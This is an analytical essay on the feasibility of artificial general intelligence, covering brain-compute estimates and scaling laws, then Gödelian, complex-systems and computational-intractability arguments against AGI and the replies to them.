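Carmack guessed in the same interview that AGI still needed about half a dozen more insights, and said, "Nobody knows how to do it." He gave a 60% chance of clear signs of success by 2030 and 95% by 2050. In *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), from the Alberta research institute Amii, he describes teaching a robot to play a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick, to work on problems he considers fundamental and unsolved. According to Amii, Sutton works with him at his company, Keen Technologies, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

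### Birds, brains and aeroplanes

In a speech at the University of Toronto, reported by The Decoder, Sutskever said his basic reason for optimism was that "the brain is a biological computer," and asked why a digital computer couldn't do the same things. A common answer is that the brain is much more complicated than any artificial network. Neurons probably don't learn by the method engineers use to train networks, they communicate through many chemicals, and the brain can put its parts to new uses after an injury.

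Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks such lists prove almost nothing. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s drawing up the same kind of list about flying machines. The sceptic points out that birds flap, while the planned machines have fixed wings and propellers. Birds also regrow lost feathers and soar for long distances without moving their wings, and nobody knows how they soar. All of this was true at the time, but people still built aeroplanes.

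This is because, he argues, evolution produces complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. Bigger brains and longer childhoods have evolutionary drawbacks, so natural selection favours tricks that save neurons and instincts that replace learning. Even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain were enough for human-level intelligence, our brains would still be as intricate as they are. We should expect this intricacy whether AI is easy or hard, so it isn't evidence for either.

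Kokotajlo also argues that the Wright brothers' insight and experiments determined who flew first, but probably not the decade. He and a research assistant collected figures for old engines and found that their power for a given weight rose over time and reached that of bird muscle at around the time the brothers flew. He suspects that the size of a neural network and the length of its training matter in the same way as engine power. More power means that more designs will work, so people find one sooner, but it doesn't rescue a bad design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine wouldn't have flown even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

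A sceptic can still argue that the brain has a property AI lacks, but also has to show that AI needs that property and that researchers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have large enough networks. Kokotajlo thinks someone could make a good argument of this kind from people's ability to learn from little data, though he didn't find it convincing himself.

His criticism of the lists seems right. His forecast from aeroplanes is much shakier, and he calls it weak evidence. It rests on one invention, and he says he would like to see others studied. Some would probably support the opposite conclusion. Any bacterium can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals, but engineers still have no machine that can, despite having far more energy and material.

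### A lifetime of thinking, counted in FLOP

If size and training are what matter, the next question is whether computers have caught up with the brain in computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the computing power needed. He relied most on estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and calculated the most computation that the brain's energy supply could support under the laws of physics. The fourth method, which he treated only briefly, starts from how much information moves around the brain.

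Carlsmith finds it plausible that matching the human brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These estimates assume the right software. A machine that works differently from a brain might need less.

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. On the central estimate, then, the computation in a brain from birth to the age of 30 is roughly

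10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research institute, lists is the one for the language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison depends heavily on which estimate of the brain one uses:

| Brain, in FLOP/s | 30 years of life, in FLOP | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
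| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | one two-thousandth |

Somebody may well have done a larger training run in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers often keep secret how much they use.

So unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely, machines no longer lack the arithmetic to learn what a person learns in 30 years. Other obstacles may remain. FLOP/s don't measure memory or how fast a computer can move data, and Carlsmith warns that the right software "may be very hard to create". The sum also leaves out the computation evolution used to shape the brain a baby is born with.

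The same comparison also gives optimists a reason for doubt. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), leading models have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the lifetime figure, since at least GPT-4 in March 2023. Yet GPT-4 was far from matching a well-educated adult across the full range of tasks. Either today's training methods get much less out of each operation than the brain does, or the brain performs more operations than the central estimate. Sutskever told Patel that neurons may compute more than people think, and that this could make things more difficult.

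### How forecasts from the brain have fared

Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when computers would equal the brain. Both knew that a computer also needs the right software, and they gave separate reasons to expect it. They were right to do so, because hardware alone has turned out to be a poor guide to when machines will match people. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them would have reached the central estimate for the brain for about $100,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was already hundreds of times above it. Yet no program that year made any of these machines as capable as a person.

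Forecasts that also count training have done better, though it is too early to call them right. The optimist in Kokotajlo's essay expects human-level AI within a few years of the first networks that are as large as a brain and trained for as long as a human lifetime. If a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, developers reached the training half of that milestone by early 2023 at the latest. About three and a half years later, people in the field still disagreed about whether any machine had reached human level. If the figure is 10²⁶ FLOP, developers reached it only in about 2025, and the optimist's few years have hardly begun.

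The other half of the milestone is harder to check, because companies seldom publish the size of their models. In 2023 Carmack estimated that the brain was at least 500 times the size of GPT-3, treating a network weight as similar to a brain connection. He thought this comparison was much too pessimistic, because brains are slow and sloppy and do a lot that isn't important. It is too early to judge his forecast for 2030.

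### Scaling laws

More direct evidence comes from training networks of different sizes and measuring what happens. As developers use more computation, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a *scaling law*. They measure the error as *loss*. For each piece of text, they take the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and then its natural logarithm with the sign reversed. The loss is the average of these numbers. One common form of the law is

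L(C) = E + k / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the computation used in training, assuming developers divide it sensibly between a larger network and more text. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Researchers find E, k and α by fitting the curve to completed training runs.

For example, suppose that E is 1.7, α is 0.15, and a model trained with 10²² FLOP has a loss of 2.1. These are round but fairly realistic numbers. The removable part of the loss is 0.4, and 100 times the computation shrinks it by a factor of 100^0.15, or about 2. The loss falls to 1.9 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.8 at 10²⁶, so each hundredfold increase in computation reduces the loss by half as much as the one before. Roughly speaking, the model's typical probability for the correct next piece rises from 12% to 15% and then to about 17%, and it can never get above 18%.

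Companies like such curves because they can tell roughly what they will get before they pay for it. Sutskever called pre-training a very low-risk way to invest, compared with telling researchers to go away and come up with something.

The curve predicts a model's loss, but it doesn't by itself predict the model's abilities, which are what customers pay for. One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Much of that text is routine, so a model could become much better at chemistry while its average barely moved. Another reason is that many abilities require a long series of correct steps. If a calculation has 20 steps and any mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish correctly about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden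 new ability. Someone who knew only the next model's loss couldn't tell whether it would be able to do the calculation. They would have to train the model and test it, or extrapolate from earlier models' results on similar tasks.

Developers may also find it harder to keep scaling up training. Sutskever points out that the supply of text is finite. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI warns that when runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips. Much of the computation now goes into reinforcement learning, where Patel said he knew of no relationship between computation and performance as clean as the one for pre-training.

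Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built its early large language models, and he has become more doubtful about scale. He told Patel that the years from about 2020 to 2025 were an "age of scaling" and that the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". He doesn't believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, because today's models generalise much worse than people do. He still expects success and sees how well people learn as proof that a better method exists. He also notes that good ideas have often needed little computing power to test. AlexNet, a network he helped to build, transformed computer vision in 2012 and ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips.

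If Sutskever is right, the main thing missing is an idea, and bigger computers help mostly by letting people try more ideas. A year after that interview, the question is still open. Models have become far more capable, but their developers don't publish how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods.

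## Arguments that no machine could do it

Sutskever thinks researchers are missing an idea and will probably find it. Some philosophers and scientists think no such idea exists, because human minds do things that no computer could do, even in principle. The best-known argument for this comes from mathematical logic. A more recent one comes from the study of complex systems, and its defenders published a new version in October 2026.

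### Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* is a fixed list of starting assumptions, called axioms, with fixed rules for deriving other statements. A proof is a chain of such steps, which a clerk could check without understanding it. The system is *consistent* if its rules never lead to both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable.

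Gödel found a way to encode statements about proofs as statements about numbers. This let him write an arithmetical statement, now called the system's *Gödel sentence*, which amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in this system." He showed that if the system contained a proof of this sentence, it would also contain a proof of the opposite, so it would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, then, the sentence cannot be proved in it, and since that is what the sentence means, the sentence is true.

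### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that minds are not machines. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of parts, so it has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions.
2. Someone could therefore write them all down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the ones provable in that system.
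3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine isn't an adequate model of the person's mind.
6. This works against any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

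Lucas argues that giving the machine the missing sentence as a new axiom only produces a different machine, which has a Gödel sentence of its own. Building in a procedure that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because the machine with the procedure also corresponds to a formal system with a Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to move first by naming a particular machine, and he then finds something it can't do.

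Turing had already discussed an argument of this kind in 1950. His short answer was that logicians had proved limits on any particular machine, but nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted all of them. The short answer is much harder for Lucas to deal with than this last point, to which he has a fair reply. He is trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not better, and for that he needs just one failure from each machine.

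### Do we know that we are consistent?

The trouble is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove that too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To remove the "if", the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if our reasoning followed a consistent formal system, we should expect to be unable to establish that the system is consistent, and we may well be unable to.

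Lucas knew of this objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. In an inconsistent system you can prove anything, including the Gödel sentence, so such a machine would escape the argument. Lucas answered that an inconsistent person would be willing to assert anything, whereas we treat our contradictions as mistakes and correct them when we notice them. He also thought that we can reasonably assert our own consistency on informal grounds, and that we must assume it to think at all.

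But we might have to assume that our reasoning is consistent and still be wrong, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes. Our reasoning could contain a contradiction so deep that nobody has found it. Lucas himself mentions a similar case, in which the common-sense notion of a set turned out to lead to contradictions.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a further difficulty in 1967. To construct a system's Gödel sentence, you have to understand the system well, and the one behind human reasoning might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. Perhaps they could help write the sentence down, but somebody would still have to see that the system is consistent. There is no reason to think that a mathematician given a complete description of a human brain could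 tell whether it would ever lead its owner to a contradiction about numbers.

C.H. Whiteley, in his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He argued that people have similar limits. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", although the rest of us can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas's mind is of a different kind from ours.

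Turing had also argued, in a 1947 lecture quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. The theorem limits only systems that never contradict themselves. A language model makes mistakes and contradicts itself, so the theorem doesn't directly limit what it can output. Lucas would reply that the theorem still applies to a machine that corrects its mistakes. This is true if the corrected output is consistent, but Lucas would need to know that it is.

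### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version relies on the idea of a *sound* system, one that never proves anything false. He first concludes that mathematicians don't find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this but sees no threat to AI, because our mathematical ability could come from a sound algorithm that we can't recognise as sound.

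Penrose (1996), in an answer to his critics, grants that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. Our remote ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so natural selection had no reason to give them an extraordinarily sophisticated algorithm for it. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. Sutskever starts from much the same observation and concludes that evolution gave us a good general way of learning, which a machine could also have. Penrose needs a separate reason to think the general ability isn't computational, and here he is judging what is plausible rather than proving it.

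His second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm. In Chalmers's summary, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
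5. But I am F and I am assuming that I am F, so my reasoning now has the same power as F′.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers regards this as a much better argument, with no obvious flaw. He eventually traced the problem to the claim that I know my reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction even without supposing that I am F. Suppose you are certain that you never believe anything false, and consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If you believed it, it would be false. Since you are certain that you have no false beliefs, you conclude that you don't believe it. But that is what the sentence means, so you now believe it, which makes it false. Chalmers gives a formal version, adapted from a suggestion by Daryl McCullough. Nothing in it depends on whether you are a computer, so Penrose had blamed the wrong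 assumption for his contradiction.

Penrose replied that the paradox arises only if you are allowed to judge every kind of sentence. He restricted his argument to claims that a particular computation will never finish. The statement that F is consistent can take this form, since it means that a computer searching F for a contradiction would never finish, but the sentence about your own beliefs can't. He also said that mathematicians' mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them against a standard they can in principle grasp.

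It is a serious reply, but logicians have had trouble turning the whole argument into a proof. Koellner (2018) found in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to sentences about truth and provability, and such notions tend to produce paradoxes. *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* reports that there is no straightforward way to formalise the argument in a consistent theory. According to *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), the logician Stanisław Krajewski also rejected both Lucas's and Penrose's arguments, as Gödel and other leading logicians had before him.

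In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable. Koellner proved this either/or statement in a formal system that includes the notions Penrose needs. Lucas believes that Gödel privately favoured the first option. But the second doesn't seem unlikely, because nothing guarantees that humans can solve every problem about numbers.

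Even if Lucas were right, a machine could still meet any of the usual definitions of AGI. He accepts that machines may one day outdo us in nearly every respect, and that each one would fail only at questions such as its own Gödel sentence. He also allows that a very complicated artefact might become unpredictable and begin "to have a mind of its own". He would then stop calling it a machine, but people would still have built it.

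### Organisms as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make no use of Gödel. They are materialists, who think that the mind is entirely physical. They first set out their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it against objections. The argument is roughly this:

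1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

A complex system, in their sense, evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed range of possible states. A mechanical watch is merely complicated, because a few equations describe how it runs. They say faster computers wouldn't help, because we would still lack a model of the system.

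### A bet that is good on average and ruins most people

The formal part of their case rests on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic for some quantity if that quantity's average over one long history equals its average across all possible histories. For example, the average roll will be about 3.5 whether you roll one die 6,000 times or 6,000 dice once each. In a *non-ergodic* process, the two averages differ or the average over time never settles down, so one history may be a poor guide to the others.

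Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who goes on for a long time will win about half the rounds and lose about half, and the typical factor per round is therefore

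√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. Suppose you start with $100. After two rounds you have $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but in three cases out of four you have lost money. After 100 rounds the average has risen to about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead at that point, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

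### From the bet to the limits of learning

A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the program, xᵢ is one of the n examples, yᵢ is the right answer for that example, and ℓ measures how far off the program's answer was. A low average error in training suggests a low error in future only if the future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up about as often as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the examples a program is given in use will always differ from those it learned from, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

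Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, and a program that learned to price houses during a boom may do very badly in a crash. But it doesn't follow that machines can't learn about non-ergodic processes. The gamble is non-ergodic, and two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. They say that this simple case doesn't generalise, because real complex systems lack its recurring patterns. In that case the lack of patterns, rather than non-ergodicity, makes learning impossible, and they have to show that human life has too few patterns for a machine to learn from.

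As another example, suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. In the long run, any one history has either 90% or 10% heads, but the average across histories is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a program that has seen many such histories can learn to recognise the coin after a few tosses. Language models also learn from many histories, since millions of people wrote the text they train on.

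### Their answer to the argument from physics

Chalmers's argument from emulation relied partly on the idea that computers can simulate physical systems. The physicist David Deutsch gave this idea its strongest form in 1985, when he proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that physics offers only very incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings. They add that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. Nobody could measure that state for a brain, because it would include something like 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible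 history and wouldn't predict an open, changing world.

The point about measurement is a good argument against copying a particular brain particle by particle, but emulation is only one route to AI. The last reply seems to fail because a person's life is also just one history, and a person can't predict the world either. A simulation that coped as well as that person would already match human intelligence.

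Landgrebe and Smith respond similarly to arguments based on the proof that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. As they say, the proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. They add that in a changing world there may be no fixed function to approximate.

### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

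William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He objects first that they confuse what nobody knows how to do with what nobody could ever do. Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith also call their result a mathematical impossibility, but they give no such proof. They say that a solution would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

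He also rejects the idea that a machine needs to reproduce the workings of the brain. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to reach some point in that range, by any method. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. This is probably the most damaging objection, because the program that beat Kasparov at chess didn't contain a model of Kasparov, and a language model is a model of text rather than a brain.

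Landgrebe and Smith also say in the book that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that is to take over complex tasks from people, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers have never been that reliable. We all act on incomplete models of the world, and he thinks we have to, because anyone who tried to take everything into account could not act at all.

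The 2026 paper doesn't mention Rapaport's review, but it accepts that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and gives language models as an example. It maintains that computers can't reproduce the *total* behaviour of the brain. That may be true, but it would rule out AGI only if a machine needed to reproduce all of that behaviour, and the paper doesn't show that it would.

The book also made the testable claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, although he doesn't believe it understands what it produces.

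### Why would people escape?

People also learn from the past and live in a changing world. If learning from past data can't prepare a machine for new situations, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain how it prepares people. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence, but naming it doesn't explain how it works. The claim that the brain has no preparation also seems wrong, since a human adult has had decades of experience, in a body and brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. And people often respond badly to what is new to them, as many investors do in a financial crisis.

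People may cope with change because they keep learning. If so, a machine that kept learning might cope too, and today's systems mostly lack this ability for reasons unrelated to ergodicity. Or perhaps living tissue does something no computer can imitate, but that is what the argument was supposed to establish. Landgrebe and Smith add that much of our intelligence is practical and unconscious, and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. But a robot can produce its own data by trying things out, as Carmack's Atari-playing robot does.

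They criticise existing benchmarks at length but concede that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. They also predict that tests with constantly renewed material, which developers can't train for, will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 already count against this prediction, at least for small, artificial worlds.

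### Arguments from life and agency

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith make the related argument that machines aren't alive, and that to build a living one we would have to model organisms well enough to re-create all their essential parts, which are themselves complex systems. Rapaport replies that, even if this is right, it shows only that nobody can model life *fully*. He also points out that a simulation of some things is the real thing. A simulated calculation gives the right answer, though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he believes thinking can be like calculation in this respect.

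Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a different argument from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). An organism has to keep itself alive, so it has goals of its own, and it finds new uses for the things around it. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance. They argue that an algorithm works only within the possibilities its programmer has defined, so it can't find truly new uses as an organism does.

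A programmer does have to fix the basic actions a machine can take, but this restricts the machine less than they suggest. A language model chooses from a fixed list of pieces of text, yet nobody has to list the sentences it can write, and one of those sentences could describe a use for a screwdriver that nobody has thought of. Their point about goals may be stronger, because a machine that doesn't have to stay alive might never have goals of its own. But it could still do intellectual work as well as we do if people gave it the goals.

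## The argument that learning human-like thought is computationally infeasible

Some sceptics accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so a computer could in principle do it. But they deny that anyone could find the right program by training on examples, however good the data and the method. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith's argument from non-ergodicity, theirs doesn't depend on the world changing after training. They conclude that the learning would take more computation than anyone could supply, even if the engineer trained and tested on exactly the same kind of data.

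### How the number of steps grows

Suppose you are planning a party and have a list of conditions, such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carla". Each guest is a yes or a no, so ten possible guests make 1,024 possible parties, and every further guest doubles the number. You could have a computer try them all, a billion a second, but this soon becomes hopeless:

| Guests (n) | n² | Possible parties (2ⁿ) | Time to try them all |
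|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | about a billion | 1 second |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise it is *intractable*.

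The party problem, known as satisfiability, belongs to NP, a large family of problems whose proposed solutions, like a guest list, are quick to check. Satisfiability is also *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

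Problems that look alike can differ enormously in how hard they are to solve. The party problem becomes easy if each condition mentions only two guests, because leaving out one guest forces you to invite another and you can follow the consequences. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2019), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave an older example. Euclid's method quickly finds the largest number that divides two numbers, but nobody knows a similarly fast way for an ordinary computer to find the divisors of one large number.

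### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. The data contain no errors or bias, and each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A suitable program exists and may even run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding it.

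They call this task AI-by-Learning. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and each behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia starts with a whole number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, which describes how people behave in different situations. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

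Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability of at least δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but they must be *non-negligible*, which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

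This is a very weak requirement. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 of them, a program choosing at random would do something human-like 1% of the time. With situations 100 digits long and d = 2, the required margin over chance is one in 10,000, so a program that does something human-like 1.01% of the time meets the requirement.

### The theorem and its proof

The paper's *Ingenia Theorem* is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that mathematicians already know to be hard. Here the other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw examples, each a string of n zeros and ones with a label that is either 0 or 1, and you know that one of two things is true:

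- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label correctly every time.
- No program of size at most k is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n, this is almost exactly a coin toss.

The problem is to decide whether the labels follow a rule perfectly or were assigned at random. If the rule is complicated enough, the labels may look random until you find it, and there are about 2ᵏ programs of up to k bits to try. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

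The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two behaviours and one is right, so chance is 1/2.
3. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that does noticeably better than 1/2. If no program beats chance, it can't have found one.
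5. The best program's score therefore shows which case is true, so Ingenia has a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

If no such method exists, as nearly everyone believes, then Ingenia can't have the method in step 1 either.

### What they conclude about engineering and the mind

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity such as language or reasoning. They say building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because engineers who could quickly make the pieces and fit them together would have a fast method for building the whole. Since Ingenia has better data than any real engineer, they think the real task is at least as hard as the theorem implies. They think today's systems seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously, and that however much the systems improve,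 they will be "off by light-years".

Van Rooij and colleagues also worry about psychology, where some researchers treat AI systems as models of human thought, or even use them in place of people in experiments. They call such systems "decoys", and they call the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it *makeism*. They would rather use the theory of computation to check explanations. For example, if a theory implies that people solve an intractable problem whenever they plan their day, the theory needs revising, and a psychologist can discover this without building anything. This seems like good advice whether or not the theorem is about human minds.

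### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between the task that the infeasibility paper describes and the one in its proof. In the description, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2 of the proof, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem has, and in the paper's appendix the learning method has to work "regardless of the distribution". But Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, and such a method may not work on other distributions.

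The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a suitable program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known roughly this since Valiant's 1984 paper. It remains an open question whether human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

The paper does require that a computer can generate examples from D quickly, and van Rooij has implied that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that this requirement still allows a great deal that isn't human behaviour. For example, a computer can quickly produce examples with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner has no pattern to find. Human data have much more structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs they look at show objects made of recognisable parts. A learner can use such structure to rule out most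 possibilities in advance.

This illustrates the difference between worst-case and typical hardness. The theorem lets the program fail in most situations as long as it beats chance on average. But it is still a worst-case result about distributions, because it shows only that every fast method fails on some distribution. Guerzhoy compares the paper's conclusion to calling one satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is NP-hard, without checking whether each of its conditions mentions only two guests, which would make it easy. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables, because the worst cases seldom come up in practice.

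The lower-bound claim fails for the same reason. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the task is easier overall.

### Would the proof rule out things that machines and people have learned?

Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so one can replace human behaviour with something else. Guerzhoy replaces it with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test object-recognition programs. The same steps would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet AlexNet learned to do it in 2012.

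Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, which is telling dark pictures from bright ones by whether their average brightness is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for pictures of any size, and the proof would rule it out too. The example avoids an objection that a defender could make about ImageNet, which is that it is a single collection with pictures of limited size, whereas the theorem is about how the difficulty grows.

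Language models allow a test on human behaviour itself. If a model chooses among 100,000 pieces of text, and 100 of them could sensibly come next in a passage, picking at random would succeed 0.1% of the time. Today's models do far better than that, and the theorem's standard requires only that they do slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems make too many errors to meet even this low standard, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. But a program can make many errors and still do slightly better than chance.

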